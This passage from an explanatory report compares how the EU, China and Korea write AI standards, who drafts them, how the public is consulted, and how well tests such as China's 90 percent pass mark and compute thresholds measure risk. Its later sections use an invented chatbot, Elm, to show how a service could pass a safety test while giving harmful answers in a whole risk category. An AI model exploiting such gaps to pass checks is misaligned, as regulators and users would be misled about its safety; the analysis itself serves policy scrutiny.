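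The industry share also depends on how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultancies with companies, partly because consultants do not have to disclose publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. On a questionnaire, a self-employed consultant might choose "independent". Moving seven of the 24 consultants into that category would reduce the industry share in the table to less than half.

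The campaign group published its method and numbers, so its count is easier to check, but the group campaigns against corporate lobbying and could not confirm every person's membership. The questionnaire reached members directly, but without a response rate its result is weak evidence. Companies and consultancies probably hold around half the places, and neither count supports a more exact figure.

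### Influence beyond the headcount

Each national standards organisation agrees a position in its own committee and then votes on the drafts. Companies are well represented in these committees too. According to Corporate Europe Observatory figures reported by Euronews (2025), the corporate share of the national AI committee was 58 percent in the Netherlands, 56 percent in France and 50 percent in the UK, which still takes part in European standardisation. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

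A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, also saw experts from one company who sat in different national delegations defend each other's comments.

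The campaign group found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position agreed by the national committee, so these employees could not simply speak for Microsoft, but they could still influence how their committees reached a position.

Writing a standard also takes far more time than attending meetings. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people in that country follow the work and at most five write the text. The most active experts gained a larger role across JTC 21 in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC asked the committee to have small groups of "already active experts" finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to ETUC. The wider working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments.

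Some experts objected, and JTC 21's chair prepared a plan that took their concerns into account. Small groups write faster, and the committee had missed two deadlines. But the experts who are already active are often those whose employers pay for their time.

Large companies do not always get the standards they want. A Microsoft employee was the editor of both ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that the Commission rejected as a basis for the AI Act's quality management rules, and JTC 21's own quality management standard. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies pushed hard for the EU to adopt the international standard. JTC 21 agreed instead to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year, which gave the companies more time before the rules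 applied to them.

### Consumers, workers and small businesses

EU law gives four interests a right to be represented in European standard-setting, and the EU pays organisations to represent them, but these organisations have no vote. The grants in the table are yearly averages for all their work on standards, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
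| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized businesses | €1.65 million | Convenes the group writing the risk management standard |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness group; active in several working groups |

Together the four receive about €4.2 million a year. The European Commission says EU funding has grown and covers most of their costs, but concedes that they still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a shortage of people who understand standards. ETUC receives less than a quarter as much as Small Business Standards, although workers and job applicants have a lot at stake in the rules for hiring tools. Its representative, Natalia Giorgi, told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering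 feedback while taking part in the meetings was a full-time job.

Small Business Standards has the most influential position of the four because it convenes Working Group 2, which is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. As convenor, it leads the discussion and judges when the group has reached consensus. A representative of small firms therefore leads the work on prEN 18228, the draft that lets providers decide what level of risk is acceptable.

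Small firms' preferences about that draft are hard to predict. Alder, the invented maker of a hiring tool, might want to choose its own limit on wrongful rejections, or it might equally prefer a fixed number so that it could spend less on lawyers. Either way, its interests differ from those of the applicants it assesses.

Several groups outside the official four also take part, including Equinet (a network of public equality bodies), 5Rights (which works on children's rights) and Algorithm Audit (which examines algorithms for bias). The membership may broaden further if the EU adopts the Commission's proposed reform of standard-setting. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects open-source organisations in particular to benefit, though she writes for a group that promotes open source.

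### Who checks the European drafts

Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21 without a vote. Five of them work in the AI Office unit that supervises compliance with the Act. The other two, who work on cybersecurity and on coordinating digital standards, are less involved.

The Commission can hire outside consultants for the final assessment of a standard. It used the consultancy EY for earlier standards, but EY advises technology companies and has people in JTC 21. The Commission decided to have its own staff assess the AI standards, which avoids this conflict of interest. Its staff may also catch problems sooner, since the Commission says that when it relied on consultants, standards often reached the final stage with faults that led to rejection or more revision.

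The disadvantage is limited capacity. About a dozen officials reviewed the drafts in February 2025, roughly one for each of the ten subject areas. They came from the AI Office, the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's scientific service) and a team that coordinates standards. The Commission describes its staff's relevant expertise as technical knowledge of AI and experience with standards.

Officials with that background can spot a test that another laboratory could not reproduce. Judging whether a five-point difference in wrongful rejections is compatible with equality law requires different knowledge. The Commission employs many lawyers who could advise on this, but its description of the review does not mention them.

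The European Ombudsman's November decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and described the Commission's review as meaningful and substantive. But by then only the quality management standard had completed the review and been cited. The risk management standard will be a harder test because it deals much more directly with harm to people.

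### Who drafted China's standard

China publishes the names of those who draft its standards, whereas JTC 21 keeps its members' affiliations confidential. TC260 oversaw GB/T 45654-2025, whose preface names 41 organisations and 84 individuals. Judging by their names, the organisations fall into four groups.

| Type | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 23 | 56% | Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud |
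| Universities | 8 | 20% | Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan |
| State bodies | 6 | 15% | China Electronics Standardization Institute, State Information Center |
| Research institutes and laboratories | 4 | 10% | Two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |

The corporate share is almost the same as in Corporate Europe Observatory's count for JTC 21, but these numbers greatly understate the state's position in China. China Mobile and a subsidiary of China Telecom count as companies here, although the state controls both. Most of the universities and research institutes are public too.

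The state bodies also have close links to the authorities that enforce the rules. CNCERT/CC, a cybersecurity emergency centre, is under the Cyberspace Administration, the authority that decides on filings. Another body is a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Their presence fits the standard's emphasis on public order, although the preface does not show who proposed which rule.

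At least seven of the companies offer generative AI to the public: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, iFlytek, Kuaishou, MiniMax and 01.AI. They therefore helped write a test that their own services have to pass. Others sell related products. For example, Sangfor and Topsec make security software, and Enflame designs AI chips.

The model developers could have told the committee how often their systems produced banned or discriminatory content. This would have helped the committee avoid a pass mark that no service could reach, but it would also have given the companies a chance to argue for one that their current models already met. Without a record of the discussions, outsiders cannot tell how much either consideration influenced the 90 percent figure.

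Some of the people the standard is meant to protect have no organisation on its list of drafters. Nine of the standard's 31 risks concern discrimination, but the list includes no group representing women, disabled people or ethnic minorities. It also includes no consumer association or trade union. The standard has special rules for medical information and psychological counselling, but no hospital or medical association is listed. It also covers intellectual property, but no publisher or authors' group is listed. All 23 companies on the list appear to be Chinese, although the rules also apply to foreign developers that offer services to the mainland public.

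University staff may have supplied some of the missing knowledge. The China University of Political Science and Law is on the list, and large universities such as Peking have medical and law schools. But the preface names the individual drafters without giving their employers or subjects, so it is hard to tell from the list what they specialise in.

### Who wrote Korea's decree and guidelines

Korea's science ministry was responsible for the enforcement decree and the notices, and set up a working group to prepare them. It could draw on several public bodies for the guidance. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* names some of these bodies but not the people who did the writing.

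On the day the Act took effect, the National Information Society Agency, a public agency for digital policy, published guidelines on high-impact AI, generative AI and the duty of foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative. The guidelines carry the agency's name, but its own staff may not have written all of the text.

The standards association TTA has more experience with testing. In 2023 and 2024, it worked with the ministry to produce eight guidebooks that set out development requirements and items to verify in fields including medicine, self-driving vehicles, security and hiring. TTA therefore had to consider how a hiring tool differs from a medical one before the Act's guidelines existed. It also designed the scoring method in the high-impact guideline.

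In 2023, the ministry and the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a policy research body, published ethics checklists for developers and users of AI, including separate ones for chatbots, writing tools and image recognition.

Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute. The AI Basic Act later gave it a legal basis. DLA Piper describes the Institute's task as AI safety research and says the Institute may help develop standards for human oversight. On this description, the Institute advises on safety but does not decide whether a company's remaining risk is acceptable.

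The Institute could become more important for high-performance AI. The results that developers send the ministry may include tests for dangerous capabilities, and an official without technical training would struggle to tell whether the testers had really tried to bring those capabilities out. The Institute is the obvious place for the ministry to find someone who can judge this.

The science minister has overall responsibility for running the Institute, and is also responsible for AI policy and enforcing the Act. Since the Act is meant to promote the industry as well as regulate it, the Institute's researchers may sometimes have to give unwelcome advice to the ministry that oversees them. The ministry would find a published assessment harder to ignore than a private one.

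The National AI Strategy Committee has a better claim to make value judgments because its chair, the president, is elected. Its members include ministers and private-sector experts. It can add safety measures for high-impact AI, which could make the general duties stricter. Other government agencies have the expertise in particular fields, and DLA Piper expects the privacy, communications and competition authorities to keep handling AI problems in their own areas.

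### What it takes to judge an acceptable risk

Deciding whether Alder may sell its hiring tool would take several kinds of knowledge. Engineers and statisticians can measure the rates of wrongful rejection and estimate how much a different design would reduce them. A lawyer can say whether equality law allows the difference in rates that remains.

Someone who knows the field can explain how a rejection can harm an applicant. A recruiter knows whether employers that use the same tool will all reject the same person. A disabled applicant knows how easily a CV gap arises and how long another might last. An ethicist can then set out the competing claims and find inconsistencies in how the company treats them. Leaving any of these people out makes it easier to overlook a serious harm.

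| Knowledge | JTC 21 | Drafters of the Chinese standard | Korean ministry and agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and testing | Companies, academics | Model developers, laboratories, universities | TTA, AI Safety Institute |
| Law | Equinet; Commission observers explain the Act | One specialist law university; state bodies | Ministry; privacy and other authorities |
| Ethics | Some; also drafting a standard on the skills of AI ethicists | No specialist body named | Ministry and policy institute, through ethics checklists |
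| Affected fields and people | Consumers, workers, small firms, children's rights | Mostly companies' own sectors | TTA guidebooks on fields such as medicine and hiring |

The table shows where such knowledge could come from, but not how much each body used it. JTC 21 seems to have the widest range, but its members are divided among working groups, so an expert on discrimination who joins the group on bias may have little say over the risk management standard.

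In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) wrote that standards bodies seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The criticism about expertise is now somewhat weaker. According to the Commission, far more fundamental rights specialists take part in the work on AI standards than in the work on standards for other products. In October 2025, ANEC also presented a checklist for assessing whether an AI standard adequately protects consumers' and human rights.

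More expertise does not answer the second criticism. A human rights lawyer on the committee can explain what the courts have decided, but has no public mandate to settle what they have left open. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) therefore proposes that the EU stop using standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. This rule would be clear but difficult to apply to AI, because even the choice of which groups to compare in a bias test affects whose rights the test protects.

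### Do the builders know best?

Industry replies to its critics that the people who build AI systems know best what can be tested. There is a lot of truth in this. An engineer would know that if Alder removed employment gaps from its tool's inputs, the model could still infer them from the dates of each job, which an outsider might miss. Builders are also likely to know when a model has already been trained on the test questions, or when a proposed test would take months to run.

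The European Commission similarly told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into technical specifications requires industry expertise. It also rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude the companies that provide AI systems. Orgalim, a federation of European technology industries, warns that standardisation experts are already scarce and that creating more standards organisations would spread industry's input too thinly.

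Kris Shrishak, a fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties with long experience in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory how this expertise can become an advantage. Work on a standard often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. If a company submits its existing internal policy, the discussion starts from that company's approach. The closer the final standard is to the policy, the less the company has to change.

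Knowledge of what can be tested also affects decisions about acceptable risk, because providers only have to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. If every engineer involved works for a company that sells hiring tools, and they all say that a 3-point difference between groups is the best anyone can achieve, a trade unionist or a lawyer will struggle to contradict them. Engineers from universities or independent testing organisations could check the claim, but they would need time and someone other than the companies to pay them.

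## How much say does the public have?

People outside the drafting bodies can comment on most of these texts before they become final. They usually see a draft only after officials and companies have worked on it for months, and they get two to 12 weeks to respond.

| Text | Who could comment | Time allowed | What happened to the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU quality management standard, EN 18286 | Anyone in a country with a CEN or CENELEC member | 12 weeks, or less in some countries | JTC 21 dealt with them internally |
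| EU draft on risk management, prEN 18228 | The same | About two months in Finland and in Germany, at different times | Unclear |
| Korea's enforcement decree | Anyone | 40 days | The ministry must tell commenters the outcome |
| China's draft Interim Measures | Anyone | One month | The regulator revised the text but did not publish the comments |
| TC260's draft of October 2023 | Anyone | Two weeks | TC260 revised the text |
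| China's draft national standard of May 2024 | Anyone | 60 days | TC260 revised the text |

### Commenting on a European standard

In the EU, the public's main opportunity to have a say is the public enquiry on a finished draft. According to ETUC, anyone in a member country may comment, even without belonging to the national standards organisation. Comments go to that organisation rather than directly to JTC 21. The national organisation's AI committee, where companies often hold about half the seats, decides which comments to send on and how the country votes.

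A country may also close its consultation before the European deadline. For the risk management draft, DIN (2026) opened the German consultation two months after SFS closed the Finnish one. It is unclear how JTC 21 will handle comments that arrive so far apart.

Much of the negotiation over a standard happens before the public enquiry. JTC 21's experts made more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the risk management draft before they finished it. In November 2025, the Commission also decided that it would check, before the enquiry, every standard it had requested. This should catch legal faults early, but it means the public comments on a text that experts and officials have largely settled.

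An enquiry can force changes to a draft standard. The quality management draft failed its enquiry because too few national members voted for it, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The project editor proposed a response to every comment, and ETUC reported that JTC 21 set aside five days in London in March for requests to reconsider those responses. The revised standard passed its final vote in June.

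Outsiders can't easily tell which comments affected the outcome. CEN's *Formal Vote* lists national members, partner organisations, the Commission and the committee's officers, among others, as recipients of the comments from a final vote, but does not list the public.

### Skipping the final vote

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed the delayed AI standards to skip the final vote if the enquiry result was positive. They said JTC 21 would then deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of each standard, which it would start preparing as soon as the current one was published.

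The public never takes part in the final vote, but its comments can usually be addressed in a revision beforehand. This arrangement removes that revision. For example, a trade union might comment on the risk management draft that providers should have to consult job applicants before setting their risk acceptability criteria. If most countries approved the draft anyway, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without considering the suggestion, and the Commission could cite it. A provider that followed the standard would benefit from the presumption of conformity while the union waited for the next version.

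The arrangement also gives a national organisation that likes most of a draft but badly wants one change a reason to vote against it. A draft that fails its enquiry goes back to JTC 21, which works through the comments, as it did with the quality management standard, whereas a draft that passes may go straight to publication.

ANEC, ECOS and ETUC, which represent consumers, environmental groups and workers respectively, have no vote, but they may submit a formal opinion when a draft reaches the final vote. If there is no final vote, they can still comment during the enquiry, but they too lose something: the chance to say in a formal opinion whether the committee took their comments into account.

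From early 2027, CEN plans to use a more careful version of the same shortcut for its standards in general. Under *Improving the EN Development Process*, CEN may publish a standard directly after a positive enquiry only if the committee has considered all the comments and made no technical changes. If the committee makes technical changes, the members vote on them. This would save time on uncontroversial drafts without postponing the difficult comments. The risk management draft entered its enquiry before the new rule was due to start, so the AI exception may still apply to it.

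CEN-CENELEC defended the AI exception as a temporary measure to balance speed with inclusiveness, and said it had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers and other interests. The need for speed was real, since late standards had already contributed to a sixteen-month delay in the law. But the final vote takes only about four weeks under CEN's new timetable, so most of the time saved probably comes from not having to answer the comments.

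### Who can read the drafts and the finished standards

JTC 21's drafts are confidential until the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies taking part, and under their code of conduct, experts must not reveal who said what without permission. CEN and CENELEC say the public can follow the work through JTC 21's website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers when they described these efforts to the European Ombudsman.

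During the enquiry, some national organisations let registered users read a draft online for free. Otherwise people usually have to buy it. The German edition of the risk management draft costs €173.40 or more. A company can easily afford that, but someone who wants to check one clause about disabled applicants may not bother.

The EU's Court of Justice changed the law on public access to finished standards in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland, had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on chemicals in toys and one on nickel released by products that touch the skin. The Commission refused because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN, whose members sell the standards. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

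The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024. It had already held in *James Elliott* that a cited harmonised standard is part of EU law. It now reasoned that people must be able to find out what the law requires, so that they can follow it and check whether others have. It therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure, despite the commercial harm.

The ruling helps people use a standard more than it helps them influence one. The quality management standard became part of EU law when the Commission cited it, almost nine months after its enquiry had closed. The public can now request a free copy from the Commission but can no longer comment on the text.

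### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that counted JTC 21's members, wanted access to the earlier stages. In January 2025, the Commission told it that meeting minutes went to participants but could not be made public, for data protection and copyright reasons. In May, the group formally asked for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which was writing the risk management standard.

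On July 16, 2025, before it had received an answer, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It had four demands:

- publish the affiliations of the experts
- make consultants declare their interests and clients
- publish minutes and working documents
- balance the interests represented on the committee

The European Commission answered the access request on August 28, saying that the department responsible did not receive agendas or minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It later told the Ombudsman that five people in the AI Office's compliance unit, and a few other officials, could open JTC 21's folders on an online platform that CEN-CENELEC controlled. Both statements can be true, because officials could view the documents without the Commission holding copies. This arrangement let officials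 follow the committee's work but left the public with no file to request.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on September 26. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make both technical and "broader discretionary choices" about the appropriate level of safety and protection of rights. She sent the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect documents including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

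In its reply of February 12, 2026, the Commission argued that a harmonised standard has legal effects only once the Commission cites it, so a draft is not yet part of EU law, and neither are minutes, agendas or experts' contributions. It concluded that the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling creates no overriding public interest in disclosing them. Without such an interest, EU rules on access to documents require the Commission to refuse disclosure that would harm commercial interests, and the Commission said that releasing this material would harm those of CEN-CENELEC.

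The public may still have a strong interest in reading draft standards, even though the Commission is probably right that a draft is not law. The Commission's own legislative proposals are not law either, yet it publishes them so that people can respond before they are adopted. The standards' effect on fundamental rights could be a separate reason for disclosure. The argument about commercial harm is stronger for drafts than for attendance lists, because CEN-CENELEC could lose sales if drafts were free but doesn't sell the lists. Privacy would be a better reason to withhold names, though the committee could still publish how many people worked for each company.

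The Commission pointed out that any stakeholder could review a draft during the public enquiry. That answers part of the complaint, but a draft doesn't show which company proposed a clause or whether the committee considered and rejected a stricter one.

In the European Ombudsman's letter of April 30, 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho thanked the Commission for its detailed reply but said important questions about transparency remained. She noted that the Court had not decided whether an overriding public interest might also cover agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

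The European Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, sixteen months after the complaint, and found no maladministration. She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

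The headline and the finding are consistent because an Ombudsman can find that an institution followed the rules and still think it should do more. Her suggestions don't bind the Commission, and her office has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies. The decision therefore doesn't oblige anyone to publish minutes or a list of members. It also came too late to help people comment on the risk management draft, because the German consultation had ended two weeks earlier.

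JTC 21 has since become slightly more open. It published a summary of its 2025 membership survey, which 146 of 195 eligible participants (about 75 percent) answered. That response rate makes the survey better evidence than the Commission's first description suggested, but the survey still doesn't show who employs the people who write each standard.

### Korea's draft decree

Korea's science ministry released its draft decree in September 2025, two months before the formal consultation, giving companies and campaigners an early chance to react. The consultation ran from November 12 to December 22, or 40 days, the usual minimum under Korea's Administrative Procedures Act. Anyone could comment, and the ministry had to tell commenters how it had dealt with their opinions. The decree took effect one month after the consultation ended.

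Industry mainly wanted more time and lighter duties. The ministry kept the Act's start date, but the grace period gave companies much of what they wanted, since they risk little by neglecting a duty without fines or routine investigations. The ministry had already promised the grace period when it released the September draft, so the formal consultation cannot have led to that concession.

Civil society groups wanted the rules to protect the people whom AI systems assess. They objected that the protected "users" were often the hospitals, banks and employers that operate the systems, while patients, borrowers and job applicants had few rights. The ministry did not accept this demand. Critics of the draft also failed to get the computing threshold lowered.

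The National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, criticised the decree for not defining high-impact AI clearly. It warned that the people most likely to have their rights violated remained in a regulatory blind spot. The commission's opinions are not binding, so the ministry could reject this advice.

The ministry did not do everything companies asked. When BSA objected to the draft notice in August 2026, one complaint was that the reporting deadlines were too short. But industry has more chances to press its case than the public does. BSA takes part in the ministry's study group on reforming the Act, while a rejected job applicant would probably have to wait for the next public consultation.

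### How China's 2023 draft changed

The Cyberspace Administration of China published its draft Interim Measures on April 11, 2023 and accepted comments by email and post until May 10. The final version, issued that July, was much easier to comply with.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
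| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop the output promptly, correct the model and report the matter |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
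| Users' identity | Providers must verify it | No separate duty |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No separate fines |

The change to the duty on truthfulness matters most for testing. Under the April wording, a provider would have broken the rule whenever its chatbot gave a wrong date, which no language model can avoid. The July wording requires the provider to make an effort, and the regulator can ask what it did. The list of banned content changed in a similar way, from "false information" to "false and harmful information". The first phrase covered a harmless mistake about the Qing dynasty, but the second probably does not.

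Chinese companies and legal scholars publicly criticised the draft, and several of the changes match their objections, so the criticism probably had an effect. But the regulator didn't publish the comments or explain its revisions, and outside critics were not the only influence. Six other agencies co-issued the final text, including the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning and had its own reasons to want the AI industry to grow.

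The timing also leaves some doubt about whether the formal comments influenced the Measures. The Cyberspace Administration approved the Measures at a meeting on May 23, only 13 days after the comment deadline. Officials may have started revising the draft as soon as the public criticism began, or made further changes while they sought the other agencies' agreement.

The new wording also left users worse off. A person who relied on a chatbot's false medical advice could have pointed to the April draft, which required accuracy outright. Under the final text, the provider can answer that it took effective measures. The April requirement was impossible to meet, but the final one is vague, and the regulator left TC260 to work out what would count as enough.

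### Comments on TC260's drafts

TC260 gave the public two weeks, from October 11 to October 25, 2023, to comment on its first set of tests. That is very little time to evaluate keyword libraries, sampling rules and 31 types of risk, especially for a group without technical staff. The draft's absolute ban on "erroneous content" came three months after the Interim Measures had dropped a similar requirement. TC260 later removed the ban, but it is unclear whether it did so because of comments or because someone noticed the conflict with the Interim Measures.

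The draft national standard had a longer consultation, from May 23 to July 22, 2024. China's rules for national standards generally require at least 60 days. Anyone could download the full text for free, so in this respect it was easier to comment on China's standard than on the EU's.

After this consultation, TC260 moved the 90 percent pass mark for output back into the main text. This made the standard stricter, which companies were unlikely to have asked for, so others may have commented too. But the committee could have made the change on its own initiative or at a regulator's request. It is unclear how it dealt with individual comments.

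### Was anyone asked about acceptable risk?

China came closest to asking the public how much risk to accept, because its drafts specified that at least 90 percent of answers had to be acceptable. Someone who thought that was too low could have written to TC260 and proposed 95 percent. To make a good case, though, they would have needed to know how often existing services failed and how much it would cost to improve them, information that the companies on the drafting committee had but most of the public did not. The figure was 90 percent in every version.

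The EU's enquiry on risk management could not include the question in this form, because the draft lets each provider set the level. A commenter could ask JTC 21 to set a limit or to make providers consult the people affected. But nobody could comment on the limit that Alder, a fictional maker of a hiring tool, would later choose for itself. The AI Act doesn't require Alder to ask applicants either, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's reference to the current values of society.

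The code of practice for the most capable models has the same gap. Its drafters collected comments on the rules for risk tiers and safety margins, but each company sets its own tiers and margins afterwards. In Korea, the public could object to the computing threshold, the list of fields and the fines, which affect who has duties and the penalty for ignoring them. The draft decree did not set an acceptable level of risk for the public to comment on.

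A useful consultation on acceptable risk would have to give people options to choose between. For a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 140 qualified applicants with employment gaps each year, an authority could publish the rates of wrongful rejection and ask whether employers should pay for enough human review to cut that number to 100. Applicants, employers and disability groups would probably disagree, but they could answer without knowing how the model works. The authority would need to ask only once for hiring tools in general, instead of for every product.

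## Do the tests measure the risks the laws are about?

Meeting China's 90 percent pass mark shows fairly accurately how a service handles the questions in its provider's own bank. It shows much less about failures that are rare or confined to one kind of harm. Computing thresholds, risk files and published benchmarks have different weaknesses, and some of these measures are less directly connected to the harm.

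### What a 90 percent pass mark shows

The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China suggest at least 1,000 questions for the manual check. On a test of that size, a service clearly below the pass mark would rarely pass by chance. The table shows how often a service would pass, depending on its long-run share of clean answers.

| Clean answers in the long run | Chance of passing |
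|---|---|
| 87% | Less than 1% |
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

A service at 88 percent passes about 3 times in 100. The method for testing output sets no limit on repeat draws, so its provider could try again. Ten independent attempts would give the service about a one-in-four chance of passing at least once.

These figures apply to a random sample of everything users might ask, but the assessor draws the 1,000 questions from a bank that the provider wrote. If exactly 88 percent of the answers to a 2,000-question bank were clean, a random half of the bank would reach 90 percent only about 4 times in 1,000. The test therefore measures the bank very well, but it doesn't show how closely the bank resembles real use, and drawing more questions from the bank would not change that.

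Even a realistic question bank can miss rare failures. If a service gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 times, a sample of 1,000 answers has about a 90 percent chance of containing no dangerous ones. At ten million answers a day, the service would still give about 1,000 dangerous ones. An assessor would have to read about 30,000 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

Finding one failure wouldn't change the test result either, because a single failure in 1,000 leaves a qualified rate of 99.9 percent. An average like this suits harms that are common and individually small, such as insulting stereotypes, but it is a poor measure of harms where one answer could get someone killed.

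### How a whole category can fail

Elm, the invented chatbot that could pass while helping with every weapons question, could also pass while failing every question on a whole group of risks. Suppose its bank of 2,000 questions includes only the suggested minimum of 140 on the seven risks to other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. If Elm gives harmful answers to all 140 and clean answers to the rest, its qualified rate across the bank is 93 percent and it is almost certain to pass. If it also failed all 40 questions on the reliability of sensitive services, such as medical information, its rate would be 91 percent and it would probably still pass.

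Neither the main text of the standard nor its method for testing output sets a pass mark for individual risks. Other provisions, such as the refusal test, help a little, but the refusal questions don't have to cover privacy or defamation. Intellectual property has a separate check, in which the assessor enters test questions and judges whether the service handles infringement risks effectively. This check has no minimum number of questions and no pass rate.

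One remedy would be a separate 90 percent pass mark for each risk, but that would require a much larger test. If the 1,000 questions were split evenly across the 31 risks, each would get about 32. A service that gave clean answers 95 percent of the time on every risk would then pass all 31 marks only about 9 percent of the time, because bad luck on a single risk would fail it. With 200 questions for each risk, it would pass about 96 percent of the time, but someone would have to read 6,200 answers. Setting separate marks for only the few most serious risks would mean reading fewer answers.

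### What a computing threshold measures

A computing threshold determines which developers must look for dangers, so it serves a different purpose from a pass mark. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that proposes thresholds for pausing AI development, calls compute a pragmatic though indirect proxy for risk. Developers and inspectors can count it, which leaves less room for argument than judging danger does. Developers also plan their computing before training starts, so a regulator can act early. Tests of a model's abilities come later and, the paper argues, cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose.

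A threshold also gives regulators some control over how many models they have to supervise, although the number can rise quickly. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and two exceeded Korea's 10<sup>26</sup>, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). It forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed Korea's.

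Dangerous abilities may become available below the laws' compute thresholds as better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing. Suppose the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. If a model takes 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, just above Korea's threshold, an equally capable model would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, and one trained a year later would fall below the EU's threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such gains as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of regulation. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

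The thresholds also leave out inference, the computing a model uses when it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which might perform like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> if it used 10,000 times as much computing for each answer. That much computing would be far too expensive for a free chatbot, but an attacker may need only a few good answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing regimes and found that none attached a duty to inference.

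Adding inference to the count would be difficult because developers cannot know in advance how much computing their customers will use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a lower threshold, such as 10<sup>24</sup>, for models further trained to benefit from long computation during use. This would cover more of the models the laws are meant to reach, but regulators could no longer decide who is covered from a simple count, because they would also have to judge the purpose of the further training.

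The amount of training also reveals little about what a model is for. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate ESM3, a protein-design model, as posing systemic risk, even though its training took 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. Whether or not ESM3 is that dangerous, a specialised biology model could plausibly be more useful than a much larger chatbot to someone making a weapon.

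The EU can correct these errors more easily than Korea, because the Commission can include models below the threshold, exempt models above it, and change the threshold itself without a new law. In Korea, a dangerous system below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold stays outside Article 32 unless the government amends the decree.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that computing thresholds may be most useful as an initial filter to pick out models that need closer evaluation. That seems right. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but the developer of a dangerous model that it misses may have no duty to run those tests.

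### What a complete risk file shows

For hiring tools and most other high-risk systems in the EU, an assessor will mainly check documents. A complete file under prEN 18228, the draft risk management standard, shows that someone looked for hazards and recorded what they found, but not that they looked in the right places or that the product matches its description.

A well-known example of the second problem comes from medical devices. For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system and visited the company eight times, always by appointment, without inspecting the implants or the business records. French authorities exposed the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

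In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices, although they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. EU law now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

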